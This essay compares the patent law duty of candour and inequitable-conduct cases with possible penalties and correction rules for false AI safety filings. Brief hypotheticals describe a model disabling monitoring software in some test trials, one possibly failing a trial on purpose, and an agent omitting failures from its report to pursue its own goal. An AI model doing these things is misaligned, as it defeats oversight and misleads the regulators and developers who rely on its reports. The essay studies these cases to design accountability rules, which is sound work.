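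In *Luv n' Care, Ltd. v. Laurain*, Judge Stark (2024) held that a conscious choice to misdescribe a product can show an intent to deceive. Lindsey Laurain had applied for a patent on a toddler's dining mat that seals itself to the table. She and her patent agent told the Office that an existing product, the Platinum Pets mat, did not self-seal, although they had seen it do so to some extent and had a video of it. The trial judge called this gross negligence. Stark disagreed and sent the case back, telling the trial judge to weigh all of Laurain's acts together, and then do the same for the agent. He added that the pair might have meant to deceive the Office through other people's declarations even if those people had signed in good faith. Under that rule, a developer could not excuse a filing it knew was false by having an employee who believed it sign it.

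An August 2025 decision by a federal court in Delaware is especially relevant to AI testing because it involved a quick experiment and its more careful repeat. In *Lindis Biotech, GmbH v. Amgen Inc*, Judge Williams (2025) held that two patents were unenforceable. They covered giving patients steroids alongside cancer-fighting antibodies to reduce side effects. The inventor, Horst Lindhofer, told the Office of a "surprising finding" that the steroids did not stop the antibodies from killing tumour cells. The finding came from 2002 experiments that witnesses called "quick and dirty". Lindhofer had ordered more reliable tests, and the resulting report stated at least ten times that one steroid, dexamethasone, did inhibit the killing. He signed the report on 12 April 2005 and filed the first patent application two weeks later.

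The newer data went to the European drug regulator but not to the Patent Office. In February 2011 Lindhofer gave the Office the regulator's report for an unrelated application, because it helped that application. A month later his side argued in this case that the surprising finding was a key advantage of the invention. According to Wilson Sonsini, Lindis argued that Lindhofer had thought the first experiments were enough and the later ones added nothing. The judge inferred that he knew otherwise, since he had ordered the later tests to check the first. Lindhofer could have disclosed the report and pointed out that another steroid, hydrocortisone, had little or no effect on the killing. *Lindis Decries Erasing $50M Verdict Over Inequitable Conduct* (Kass, 2026) reports that Lindis has appealed to the Federal Circuit over the loss of its $50 million verdict.

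Lindhofer had ordered the tests, signed the report and applied for the patents, so the court could find the necessary knowledge in one person. The knowledge was more divided in *Global Tubing LLC v. Tenaris Coiled Tubes LLC*, which Judge Stark decided in February 2026. Tenaris wanted a patent on steel tubing for oil wells containing 0.17% to 0.35% carbon. Its attorneys asked an inventor, Martín Valdez, whether anyone else had struggled to make such tubing. He sent them documents about an older product, CYMAX, with 0.13% to 0.17% carbon. In the margin of a draft he wrote, "I am not sure it is a good idea to disclose this document." The attorneys never filed that document, although Tenaris gave the examiner 573 other references.

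The trial judge thought the note was such strong evidence of deceit that he ruled against Tenaris without a trial. On appeal, Judge Stark sent the case back. Valdez had testified that he thought the older product fell outside the claimed range and that another paper had already disclosed it to the examiner. He was wrong about the range, because the two ranges meet at 0.17%. A court might disbelieve him, but it might also conclude that he was confused. He had also given the documents to the attorneys, which someone trying to hide them would probably not have done.

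Tenaris's later conduct looks worse. New attorneys working on follow-on patents urged the company to file the documents, and its in-house counsel at first resisted. Tenaris then split the documents into separate references and left out pages 27 to 31, including the page with the carbon figures. Even so, its accuser must prove that at least one specified individual intended to deceive the Office, and the trial judge has so far ruled only on Valdez.

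This requirement can defeat an accusation. In *Inline Plastics v. Lacerta* (2025), a Massachusetts court held patents unenforceable because the owner had deliberately left out joint inventors. The court rejected a second accusation, about the owner's description of prior art, partly because the accuser had not identified any individual who meant to deceive (Crowell & Moring, *What U.S. Patent Holders Need to Know About Inequitable Conduct Right Now*, 2026).

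### A tester, an author and a signatory

Suppose an AI developer tests whether its new model will switch off monitoring software to finish a task faster. The model does so in six of 200 trials. The tester records this in the team's database and moves to another project. A colleague writes the system card from a summary that omits the six trials, and states that the model "never interfered with monitoring". An executive asks the colleague whether the card is accurate, hears that it is, and signs it.

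Under the patent courts' approach, nobody has deceived the regulator. The author and the executive did not know about the six trials, and the tester may never have seen the card. The tester may not owe a duty anyway, because it is unclear whether running a test counts as helping to prepare the filing. Patent law mostly avoids this gap because inventors always owe the duty and usually know about their own experiments. A safety law would have to specify that people in the equivalent position, such as whoever led each evaluation, owe the duty too.

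A law could instead treat a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know. An American appeals court did this in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), after a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. It was no defence that different employees knew different parts of the story. Under this approach, the developer would count as knowing that its claim about monitoring was false. This seems fair to the regulator, which deals with the company and has no say in how the company divides its work.

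But pooling employees' knowledge cannot prove an intent to deceive, because nobody in the example decided to deceive anyone. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeals court overturned a fraud verdict against a government contractor partly because the trial judge had let the jury combine the knowledge of employees who might each have been innocent.

A duty of reasonable inquiry avoids the problem by requiring the company to check what a careful person would have checked. The Patent Office already imposes such a duty for statements of fact. Anyone who submits a paper certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that evidence supports its factual claims. The executive would probably fail that test, having asked one question of an author who had seen only a summary. The table compares the three approaches in this case and some variations on it.

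| What happened | Individual knowledge and intent | Pooled knowledge | Reasonable inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester recorded the failures but told nobody | No deceit | The company knew | Breach, if an ordinary check of the database would have found them |
| The author knew but thought a software fault had caused them | Depends on whether the court believes the author | The company knew | Breach, unless someone had good reason to blame the fault |
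| The author knew and hid them to protect the release | Deceit by the author | The company knew | Breach by the author; the executive may be innocent after a proper check |
| An AI agent logged the failures and nobody read the log | No deceit | Depends on whether a log counts as knowledge | Breach, if a sensible search of the logs would have found them |

None of the three approaches covers a developer that never ran the test.

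### When an AI agent runs the test or writes the filing

Patent attorneys already face a version of the problem in the table's last row. IPWatchdog's *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS*, a 2026 article about information disclosure statements, argues that Rule 56 does not treat applicants as knowing everything a model contains or could produce, only the information it actually shows a person. That person should then check the information and disclose the underlying document or fact, ordinarily without the model's summary. For example, if an agent reports that a model may have failed trial 112 on purpose, the regulator needs the record of trial 112 more than the agent's opinion.

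Patent Office guidance from April 2024 keeps people responsible for what they file. As IPWatchdog explains, a person must review each document listed in the statement before signing it, and cannot transfer the duty of disclosure to an AI tool. Trusting the tool to be accurate does not count as a reasonable inquiry. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that a model's mistakes can look authoritative and come with no warning, which is a good reason for this rule.

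These rules work well when a person reads the output, but badly when an agent runs 10,000 trials overnight, logs six failures and reports that everything passed. Nobody at the company would know about the failures, so Rule 56 would not require anyone to disclose them. The *Brasseler* rule would help only if something had alerted a person to the problem. A developer would therefore be safest from accusations of deceit if its staff read as little as possible.

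A standard of reasonable inquiry suits this situation better than treating the company as knowing every line of every log, since no staff could read them all. A developer that has agents run 10,000 trials can also have one search the logs for anything that contradicts the filing. As such searches become cheaper, developers will have less excuse for skipping them. A person would still need to check what the search found and read a sample of the logs, particularly if the company used the model it was testing to do the search.

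An agent might also leave the failures out of its report because it was pursuing a goal of its own. A court could ask whether the people who relied on the agent had reason to doubt its reports, without having to decide whether software can intend to deceive.

### Intent or carelessness

A law that punishes only deliberate deceit does not cover many of the false statements that mislead officials. A regulator who is falsely told that a model never interfered with monitoring is equally misinformed whether the author lied or forgot to check. Deceit is also slow to prove. Global Tubing sued in October 2017, and more than eight years later the courts had not decided what Valdez meant by one sentence in a margin.

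Requiring intent also rewards executives who arrange not to hear bad news. The federal False Claims Act, which covers fraud on government programmes, treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, and a safety law could do the same. An executive who told staff to stop reporting test failures and then signed the card would count as knowing about the failures, while one who missed a single database entry would not.

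Punishing ordinary negligence would catch more false statements, but it could lead developers to send regulators everything they have. Patent applicants do this even though courts require proof of intent. Tenaris listed 573 references but not the CYMAX documents. IPWatchdog describes another applicant who listed more than 1,000 and, as far as the record shows, did not answer when the examiner asked which ones deserved attention. Since January 2025 the Office has charged up to $800 for long lists, a fee unlikely to deter the owner of a valuable patent.

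Negligence does less harm as a standard for false statements than for omissions, because people who fear punishment for a false sentence will check or delete it instead of adding more documents, as they would if they feared leaving something out. California's law already covers unreasonable statements without requiring intent, so importing the *Therasense* test would weaken it. A legislature could keep that rule for what developers assert, require them to report certain results so that they cannot avoid liability by saying less, and punish other omissions only when someone responsible for the filing knew of the information or deliberately avoided learning it. The executive in the monitoring example would then be liable for writing "never", but not for omitting a seventh failure that nobody had recorded.

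## Penalties, corrections and who brings the case

The deterrent effect of penalizing false safety filings depends on the size of the penalty and the chance that someone will seek it. In patent law, the penalty is the loss of the patent, and the party that proves the deceit is usually a competitor the owner has sued. An AI developer that misleads California risks a fine that the largest companies earn back in minutes, and no competitor has a comparable reason to look for the deceit.

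### What the owner of an unenforceable patent loses

A finding of inequitable conduct makes the whole patent unenforceable, and sometimes related patents too. The Federal Circuit gave the example of *Consolidated Aluminum v. Foseco* (1990), where misconduct over one patent made others in the same family unenforceable. A challenger who wins may also recover its legal fees, as Becton and Nova did from Abbott.

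An owner that sues on a patent it obtained by fraud may also owe antitrust damages. The Supreme Court established this in *Walker Process Equipment v. Food Machinery & Chemical Corp.* (1965). Food Machinery had sued Walker over equipment for aerating sewage. Walker alleged that Food Machinery had sworn to the Patent Office that it knew of no public use of the invention more than a year before it applied, although it had taken part in such a use itself. The lower courts dismissed Walker's claim for damages because they thought fraud on the Office was only a defence. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that enforcing a fraudulently obtained patent can violate the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolies, and that the victim can then recover three times its losses.

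The Court held that an honest mistake is a complete defence to this liability, and that the victim must show that the patent threatened competition in a real market. A patent on one kind of sewage diffuser gives its owner little power if buyers can easily use another kind.

The Federal Circuit's *TransWeb, LLC v. 3M Innovative Properties Co.* (2016) shows how expensive a breach of the duty can be. TransWeb and 3M made respirator filters, and both had worked out how to improve the filter material by treating it with fluorine. TransWeb's founder, Kumar Ogale, handed out samples at a trade show in spring 1997. 3M applied for its patent in July 1998, more than a year later, so the samples counted as prior art.

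3M did not mention TransWeb's material to the examiner until the Office had already agreed to grant the patent. The examiner then rejected every claim. 3M answered that the samples had changed hands only under a confidentiality agreement, which would have meant they were not prior art. As proof, 3M's in-house attorney, Karl Hanson, gave the Office a confusing letter about confidentiality agreements that he had earlier sent to Ogale. The examiner allowed the claims again, but the court called 3M's answer "dubious".

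3M then sued TransWeb and lost. TransWeb had lost about $34,000 in profits and spent about $7.7 million defending itself against the patents. The trial court tripled both sums and added $3.2 million for the cost of bringing the antitrust claim, for a total of about $26 million. 3M objected that its lawsuit had failed and so had never raised anyone's prices. The Federal Circuit replied that TransWeb's legal bill was a direct result of the unlawful suit, because 3M had refused to license the patents and TransWeb had to either close that business or pay lawyers.

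### Why accused infringers do the policing

TransWeb won largely because of 3M's emails. A week before the trade show, six 3M employees had planned by email how to gather information from TransWeb there. One of the inventors, Marvin Jones, received that message on the day the show opened. He testified that he did not remember visiting TransWeb's stand, and the trial judge did not believe him. No patent examiner would have seen those emails, but TransWeb could demand them because 3M's patents were the subject of a lawsuit.

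An accused infringer has the power to get documents and a strong reason to use it, since proof of deceit defeats the whole patent. But its interest is private, and after Hazel-Atlas settled with Hartford, the deceit stayed hidden for another decade. And no one has much reason to investigate a patent whose owner never sues or threatens to.

The USPTO leaves breaches of the duty of candour to the courts. Its *Office Handling of Duty of Disclosure/Inequitable Conduct Issues*, part of the manual for examiners, tells examiners not to investigate breaches of Rule 56 or reject applications because of them. An examiner who hears of a possible breach may say only that examiners do not consider such matters. The manual cites a "lack of tools" and adds that an examiner's ruling would not stop the parties from litigating the same question.

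The Office does act when its own records can show the problem. According to USPTO's *Patent system threat detection data*, it has terminated more than 3,416 applications over falsified signatures since October 2024 and sent over 2,200 notices about applicants falsely claiming the lowest fee rate. USPTO's 2026 bulletin *Mitigating fraud and misrepresentations in patent proceedings* described a campaign against people who represent applicants without being registered to do so. In April 2026 a single order ended more than 400 applications. Officials can check a signature or a register themselves, but someone had to read 3M's emails to prove that it had misled the examiner.

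The Office can also reprimand the people involved, suspend them or exclude them from practice, according to *Candor, Disclosure, & OED*, a presentation by Covey, the head of its disciplinary office. But the Office seldom learns of a deception in time to use these powers.

### How an applicant can repair a breach

Patent law lets an applicant correct a false statement, but only by admitting that it was false. In the leading case, Rohm and Haas had misled the Patent Office about the weedkiller propanil. The company had also exposed Monsanto's selective data on the same chemical.

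In *Rohm and Haas Company v. Crystal Chemical Company* (Federal Circuit, 1983), the accused infringer, Crystal, described two affidavits from the early 1960s. In the first, Rohm and Haas compared propanil with its close relative 3,4-DCAA. It used results from December tests for propanil but from May tests for 3,4-DCAA, and plants are harder to kill in May. In December 3,4-DCAA had damaged eight kinds of plant, but the affidavit reported no effect on any of them. In the second, Rohm and Haas altered the figures for two other compounds to make them look more harmful to rice, changing damage of 30% or 40% to 100%. The examiner then allowed the broadest claim. Rohm and Haas did not deny these facts.

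In February 1973, with the application still pending, Rohm and Haas tried to correct its earlier affidavits. Its lawyers met a new examiner for two and a half hours and, by Crystal's count, presented about 3,771 pages. They showed him the original test data alongside the affidavits and let him draw his own conclusions. Crystal argued that 14 pages would have been enough. The examiner later testified that in 27 years nobody had pointed out their own earlier misconduct to him.

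The trial judge thought the company had cured the problem. The Federal Circuit disagreed and held the patent invalid, because nobody had told the examiner that the affidavits contained false statements. Judge Rich rejected Crystal's argument that an applicant can never cure a fraud. He wanted to discourage dishonesty without losing patents on inventions that deserved them, so he set out three steps:

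1. The applicant must tell the Office expressly that there is a misrepresentation and say exactly where it is.
2. The applicant must give the true facts and make clear that the Office may need to reconsider anything it decided on the basis of the false ones.
3. The applicant must show that the invention deserves a patent on the corrected record.

The applicant must take these steps openly and on its own initiative, and must later be able to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it did.

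Rich's rule applies only before the patent issues. In 2011 Congress created a procedure for granted patents, called supplemental examination. Section 257 of the U.S. Code's *Title 35* lets an owner ask the Office to consider or correct information believed to be relevant to the patent. The Office has three months to decide whether the information raises a substantial new question of patentability. USPTO's *Supplemental examination* explains that information raises such a question if a reasonable examiner would consider it important. The information need not be an earlier patent or publication, so an owner could submit an unpublished test report. If the information raises such a question, the Office re-examines the patent and may cancel claims.

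Once the Office has considered the information, no court can hold the patent unenforceable because of how the owner previously handled that information. Requesting the procedure is not an admission. The protection does not apply if someone made a detailed accusation about that handling in a lawsuit before the owner filed the request. An owner who wants to sue and keep the protection must wait until the Office has finished, including any re-examination, which can take a year or more.

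Supplemental examination is more generous than Rich's rule because the owner does not have to confess to anything. An applicant could hide a document, obtain the patent, and submit the document years later when ready to sue. To limit this, Congress required the Office to refer signs of material fraud confidentially to the Attorney General, and the antitrust and criminal laws still apply. But a dishonest owner whose claims survive re-examination keeps a patent that a court might otherwise have refused to enforce.

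### Ten minutes' revenue

California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about ten and a half minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year, about the scale of the largest AI companies in late 2026.

The fine is better compared with the value of the lie than with the developer's revenue, which is not profit. Suppose a developer's new model will earn $100 million a week, and honestly reporting a bad test result would delay its release by four weeks. The lie is worth $400 million. If the developer has a one in ten chance of paying a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $100,000. To make the lie unprofitable at those odds, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion.

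California might find several violations in one filing, and the developer could lose customers in a public scandal. But even 100 maximum fines would total only a quarter of the developer's gain. The maximum European fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $1.5 billion for this developer. The expected fine would exceed the gain if the chance of paying it were above about 27%.

Losing a patent works differently, because the penalty grows with the value of the patent. Let *H* be what the patent would be worth with only the claims an honest applicant could have obtained, *E* the extra value from deceit, and *p* the chance that a court later takes away the whole patent. If we ignore legal costs and any income before the court rules, deceit pays only when

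(1 − *p*)(*H* + *E*) > *H*, or equivalently *p* < *E* / (*H* + *E*).

Suppose a patent's honest claims are worth $90 million and deceit would add $10 million. If the applicant would lose the whole patent when caught, any chance of detection above 10% should deter the deceit. The threshold is still 10% if both values are 100 times larger. A fixed fine of $1 million would not deter a $10 million lie even if the applicant were certain to be caught.

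The chance of detection probably also rises with the value of the patent, because owners are more likely to sue over valuable patents and defendants spend more on their defence when they have more to lose.

Under the formula, the penalty does not deter an applicant who deserves no patent at all. Such an applicant's *H* is zero, so the threshold is 100% and lying is always worth trying. Judge Bryson objected to the but-for test for this reason. Antitrust damages and legal fees help because the owner then loses more than the patent.

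Congress set the penalty for a smaller offence as a multiple of the gain. Patently-O's *USPTO Implements Penalty System for False Small/Micro Entity Status Claims* (2025) explains that an applicant who falsely claims a fee discount must pay at least three times what it avoided, unless it acted in good faith. At the minimum penalty, an applicant should expect to lose money by cheating if the chance of being penalised exceeds one in three. A safety law could also use a multiple, but a court would find it much harder to calculate the gain from an early release than an unpaid fee.

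### What else a developer could lose

A legislature could use penalties other than a fixed fine. The table gives the estimated cost of each to the developer in the example, assuming that federal contracts bring in 2% of its revenue.

| Sanction | Cost to a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Californian fine | $1 million per violation | Almost nobody |
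| Fine of 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | Customers, if prices rise |
| Four-week delay to a model earning $100 million a week | $400 million | People waiting for the model |
| One year without federal contracts | $1 billion | Agencies that use its models |
| Loss of a defence against lawsuits | Whatever injured people can then recover | Injured people, who benefit |
| Ban on a responsible executive | Little, if the company can replace them | The executive |

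Delaying or withdrawing a model is the closest equivalent to making a patent unenforceable, because it takes away what the developer lied to get. It could only work where the law gives a regulator control over releases. It is also more likely to harm the public. If a court refuses to enforce a patent on a test strip, other companies can make the strip and patients may pay less, whereas hospitals and software companies that built their systems on a withdrawn AI model have to replace it at short notice. A delay before release does less harm because nobody depends on the model yet. Withdrawal makes sense if the model is dangerous, but it is a poor way to punish a false filing about a model that turns out to be safe.

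The FDA has a milder version of this sanction. The Justice Department's Supreme Court brief in *Warner Lambert Co. LLC v. Kent* noted that the agency has had a policy on false statements in drug applications since 1991. Under it, the FDA can stop reviewing a company's pending applications until the company shows that its data are reliable, while patients keep the drugs they already take. An AI regulator with the power to approve releases could similarly refuse to rely on a developer's own tests until an outsider had repeated them.

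Excluding a developer from government contracts would cost it more than most fines, but the penalty would depend on how much the government buys from it. A company that sells only to consumers would lose nothing for the same lie. Agencies with few alternative suppliers would also be tempted to grant exceptions.

Michigan's former law on medicines shows how a state can withdraw a liability defence. From the 1990s until 2024, the state protected drug makers from most lawsuits over drugs the FDA had approved. A company lost this protection if it had withheld or misrepresented information that would have led the FDA to refuse approval. This penalty does not harm users, and it grows with the injuries the product causes. But the state first has to take away injured people's right to sue honest companies, which is a lot to give up for better filings. The threat also does little to deter a developer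 that expects no accident.

A personal ban would worry an executive who could treat a company fine as a business expense. But it would not recover what the company gained, and it would increase the risk that the company chooses someone junior to take the blame. A ban would be appropriate for an executive who knowingly deceived the regulator, but not for one who made a mistake.

### Who would play the infringer's part

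AI developers can usually profit from a model without suing anyone, so there is usually no defendant with a reason to examine their filings. Someone else would have to find any deceit and bring the case.

A person harmed by a model has a strong motive to sue and can demand the developer's documents in the lawsuit. But the U.S. Supreme Court restricted some suits by injured people in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). AcroMed wanted to sell bone screws for spinal surgery, and the FDA refused twice. AcroMed and its consultant, Buckman, then split the device into two parts and applied to sell them for use in arms and legs. The FDA agreed in February 1986. Patients whose surgeons had put the screws in their spines later brought about 2,300 lawsuits. Many argued under state law that the companies had lied to the FDA about the intended use, and that the screws would not otherwise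 have reached the market.

The Court held that federal law pre-empts, or displaces, such claims. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that the relationship between a federal agency and the companies it regulates is a federal matter, and that the FDA has its own powers to investigate and punish fraud. He added that if courts in 50 states could also judge a filing, companies might send the agency "a deluge of information" it did not want. The Patent Office received such a deluge from applicants who feared accusations of inequitable conduct.

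Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the result for a narrower reason. The FDA knew of the allegations and had left the screws on the market, so the patients could not prove that the lie made any difference. He would have allowed a claim if the agency had itself found fraud and removed the product. He also objected that the majority's reasoning could leave victims without a remedy even where a lawsuit would not harm the agency.

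Lower courts have disagreed about how far *Buckman* extends. Two federal appeals courts ruled differently on Michigan's exception for fraud, and the Supreme Court split four to four over it in 2008. Yeary (2012), a lawyer who favours a broad reading, welcomed a decision that applied *Buckman* to an alleged fraud on the Coast Guard.

*Buckman* concerned fraud on a federal agency, so it does not directly protect a developer that lies to a Californian one. If Congress moved safety filings to a federal regulator, developers would have a good argument that state-law claims based only on deceiving that regulator were pre-empted. An injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim about the model itself, unless Congress barred that too. Congress could also expressly allow victims to sue once the regulator had found fraud, as Stevens suggested. Courts would then not have to guess what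 the regulator would have done.

Competing developers understand the technology and would benefit from accusing a rival. They can sometimes sue over false advertising that costs them sales, but they cannot see confidential filings. They may also fear scrutiny of their own reports, although this fear did not stop Rohm and Haas from accusing Monsanto.

Employees are the most likely to know about a missing test result. The False Claims Act generally gives a whistleblower 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The same share of California's maximum fine would be $150,000 to $300,000, which is probably too little to make up for a lost career at a leading AI company. A fine based on the company's revenue would support a much larger reward, though large rewards could also attract weak accusations.

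Only the attorney general can seek the penalties in California's SB 53. The office can demand documents before it sues, as it did with OpenAI, so it can investigate before anyone is hurt. Like an accused infringer in a patent case, it can compel the other side to produce evidence. But it has less incentive to look, because it has no product to lose and many other companies to watch. With an employee's tip, the office would know where to look and could then subpoena evidence that the employee could not safely take.

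### Corrections and safe harbours in ARI's blueprint

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that the government do most of this checking itself. Its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, describes a federal law covering developers that have used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Federal examiners would test their models and inspect their safety practices continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. If Congress funded enough examiners, they could uncover a missing test without relying on a litigant, as the patent system relies on accused infringers.

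ARI proposes that developers file confidential reports on their use of AI in AI research every quarter, and within four business days of a material change. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep the required records. A developer that found and corrected its own errors in good faith would be protected, and no developer would face a penalty "for a truthful disclosure alone". ARI does not propose an amount for the penalties.

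The word "knowingly" makes this rule narrower than California's, which does not require intent. The rule on records partly makes up for this, because a developer that deleted its test logs could be punished even if nobody could prove what the logs had contained.

ARI would also give the government emergency power to halt a model's development or recall it from use. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A false filing alone would therefore not be enough to stop a release.

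ARI rejects safe harbours, meaning rules that protect a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Passing an examination would give a developer neither immunity nor a presumption in its favour. An injured person could still argue that an approved model was unsafe, so a developer would gain less by misleading the examiners. However, ARI cannot use Michigan's method of taking away a special defence, because it gives developers no such defence.

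The protection for corrections needs more detail than ARI provides, and Judge Rich's three steps would supply much of it. Take the developer whose system card said that its model "never interfered with monitoring", when the model had done so in six of 200 trials. Under his approach, the developer would have to identify that sentence as false, report the six trials, and reassess whether the model's safeguards were adequate. Sending the regulator all 200 logs without comment would not count as a correction.

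A deadline like the one for supplemental examination would also help. A developer should get full protection only if it comes forward before an official or a journalist accuses it. Otherwise, it could wait to see whether anyone noticed the problem.

ARI's protection covers errors, so it presumably excludes a developer that deliberately lied and later regretted it. Rich allowed even deliberate deceit to be cured, but only before the Office granted the patent, when the lie had not yet harmed the public. After a model's release, people may already have relied on the false statement. Reducing the penalty for a full confession would then be better than granting immunity, and would still give the developer a reason to correct the record.

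## What the patent duty has achieved and what it has cost

Accused infringers do most of the enforcing of the duty of candour, and they can allege deceit where there was none. Court records show these allegations, and patent files show the long lists of documents that nervous applicants send to examiners. The duty's main benefit, deterring lies, is harder to observe because an applicant who decides not to lie leaves no record of the decision. Researchers therefore know more about how people use and fear the duty than about whether it improves patents.

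### How often defendants alleged deceit

When the Federal Circuit tightened the test in *Therasense*, it described the defence as "appearing in nearly every patent suit" and cited an estimate of 80%. Rantanen (2013), in *Recalibrating Our Empirical Understanding of Inequitable Conduct*, traced that estimate to a 1988 position paper by a committee of patent lawyers, who had offered no data for it.

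The court also cited a 2009 study by Christian Mammen, who reported that allegations of inequitable conduct had risen from 4% of patent cases in 2000 to 40% in 2008. Rantanen repeated Mammen's searches and concluded that much of the rise came from the database. Mammen had counted documents in Westlaw, which held far more court filings from 2008 than from 2000. A search of the same collection for "chicken" returned 285 results for 2000 and 1,610 for 2008. Mammen had also divided the number of documents by the number of cases, although one case can contain many answers (defendants' responses to a complaint). Rantanen found 538 answers in a sample of 93 cases.

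Rantanen used a different database, Lex Machina, for his own count. He included only cases in which a defendant had filed an answer, and counted a case once if any answer mentioned inequitable conduct.

| Year | Mammen's estimate | Rantanen's recount | Cases in the recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4% | 26% | 60 of 233 |
| 2004 | 25% | 32% | 455 of 1,421 |
| 2008 | 40% | 41% | 863 of 2,093 |
| 2010 | – | 35% | 741 of 2,094 |
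| 2011 | – | 29% | 706 of 2,453 |
| 2012 | – | 21% | 698 of 3,277 |

The two estimates agree for 2008, possibly because the errors in Mammen's method happened to cancel out that year. The allegation was common, but even at its peak most defendants did not make it. Swanson, in *The Exergen and Therasense effects*, called both of the court's sources deeply flawed and argued that the court had probably not needed the stricter test to discourage weak accusations.

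The timing gives Swanson some support. The decline began in 2009, two years before *Therasense*. Also in 2009, the Federal Circuit ruled in *Exergen v. Wal-Mart* that defendants must specify at the outset who deceived the Office, what the deception was, and when, where and how it happened. Courts still enforce this rule. Crowell & Moring describe a 2024 case in which a Delaware court dismissed Akamai's defence because its allegations lacked sufficient detail on both materiality and intent.

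The fall was steeper after 2011, which suggests that *Therasense* mattered too. But in September 2011 Congress stopped patent owners from suing most unrelated companies together in a single case. Owners then filed more cases with fewer defendants in each, so any one case was less likely to include an allegation of inequitable conduct. Rantanen also warned that the whole pattern might be random variation. His count included defendants who had listed inequitable conduct among possible defences and never raised it again.

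Newer figures suggest that the defence did not disappear. *The Case for Eliminating Patent Law's Inequitable Conduct Defense* (Eric Johnson, 2017) cited a later count by Rantanen and Lee Petherbridge, in which the rate stayed between 20% and 40% for about fifteen years. *The Return of the Plague* (Avery, Kempf and Liang, 2018) predicted more accusations after *Regeneron v. Merus*, which made intent easier to infer.

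### How often they won

Few allegations reached a ruling. Rantanen cites Lex Machina figures showing that defendants alleged inequitable conduct in 3,033 cases between January 2005 and May 2010, while trial courts decided the question in about 200, or roughly one in 15. Mammen's table of appeals from 2000 to 2008 lists 26 findings of inequitable conduct, 94 rulings that there was none, and 15 in which the Federal Circuit set aside the trial court's decision. In the 22 months after *Therasense*, the Federal Circuit discussed the defence in nine opinions and upheld a finding of deceit in one.

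These numbers do not show that the other accusations were false. Most patent cases settle, and an owner whose emails look bad has a strong reason to settle before a judge reads them. Rantanen noted that the worst misconduct may therefore never reach a ruling. But owners also settle to avoid the expense and embarrassment of answering weak accusations.

Kowalchyk and Johnson (2004), in *The Inequitable Conduct Defense Lives On*, explained that a patent owner's best reply to an inference of deceit was a plausible account of why it had left something out. Often only the owner's patent attorney could explain why, and the owner then risked losing the confidentiality of its legal advice. *Therasense* later eased this problem by limiting when an owner must explain itself.

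Eric Johnson thinks the courts or Congress should abolish the defence. He argues that a wealthy defendant can use it to wear down a patent owner with extra witnesses and thousands of extra documents, even if it expects the defence to fail. In his view, abolition might save "millions or even billions" of dollars, a range so wide that it suggests the total is largely unknown. He is right that the defence remains useful as a threat even when it is harder to win. But abolition would also have let 3M and Abbott enforce any valid claims that their misconduct had not helped them obtain.

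### Hundreds of references that examiners seldom use

Fear of losing a patent leads some applicants to list every document they have. Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2020) found in *Patent citations reexamined* that a small minority of applications now produce a large majority of patent citations, and that the cited patents have become less similar to the inventions citing them. The paper also reports that patents with more than 100 references make up less than 5% of recent patents but account for 46.8% of all references. On average, they list at least 16 times as many references as other patents.

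An examiner who spent one minute on each of Tenaris's 573 references would have needed nine and a half hours, nearly half the average time for an application.

Examiners apparently do not spend that time. Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2013), in *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?*, studied more than a thousand patent prosecutions and found that examiners who rejected claims relied almost entirely on prior art they had found themselves, rather than on documents from applicants. IPWatchdog's *The Value of Hidden Citations in Patent Evaluation* (2017) reports that, for 2012, examiners used 3% of applicants' citations in a rejection.

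Low use could mean that the documents are irrelevant or that examiners have stopped reading the lists. Johnson suspects the second, and adds that applicants avoid saying which documents matter because an accuser could later attack the explanation. A more favourable possibility is that applicants who know the examiner will see an old patent write claims that avoid it, so the examiner has no reason to reject them. The duty would then have worked before the application arrived, but its effect would not show up in a count of rejections.

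These studies also offer little evidence about unpublished facts, such as Monsanto's other weedkiller results. Researchers can count lists of publications more easily than anything else the duty requires applicants to disclose, but examiners probably need those lists least.

The Patent Office began charging for long lists of documents in January 2025. The total fee is $200 for more than 50 documents, $500 for more than 100, and $800 for more than 200. Tenaris would have paid about $1.40 per document. The fee might persuade an applicant with 52 documents to drop two, but it gives an applicant with 300 no reason to stop adding more, because there is no further charge. It also does not make applicants identify the important ones. In 2006 the Office proposed requiring explanations from applicants who submitted more than 20 documents, but it never adopted the rule.

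The *Therasense* majority had hoped that a narrow test of materiality would reduce the number of documents applicants submit, yet 13 years later the Office still thought the problem serious enough to introduce the new fees. Part of the reason may be that the Office has kept its own broader definition in Rule 56. But even under the narrow test, adding a document is much cheaper than arguing in court about why it was missing.

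### Evidence that the duty does some good

Petherbridge, Rantanen and Wagner (2013), in *Unenforceability*, tested whether courts were holding the right patents unenforceable. They compared 95 patents that the Federal Circuit had held unenforceable for inequitable conduct by May 2010 with four other groups: 1,000 randomly chosen litigated patents, 1,000 chosen from all patents, 235 that the court had held obvious and 80 that it had held inadequately described.

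They reasoned that if courts were catching applicants who took risks, the unenforceable patents should differ from the others. An applicant is more likely to risk deceit over a valuable patent, which may have many claims and take years to obtain, and a risk-taker will probably disclose less prior art. The results fitted this theory. The unenforceable patents had spent longer at the Office than patents in the other groups and cited significantly fewer references than either the litigated patents or those the court had held invalid.

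Petherbridge and colleagues considered whether the patents with short lists might be pioneering inventions with little prior art to cite. They thought this unlikely, because an examiner with nothing to cite against an application should approve it quickly. They found it harder to rule out that lawyers choose patents with short lists to attack. They concluded that the doctrine was working reasonably well and that abolishing it might be a mistake.

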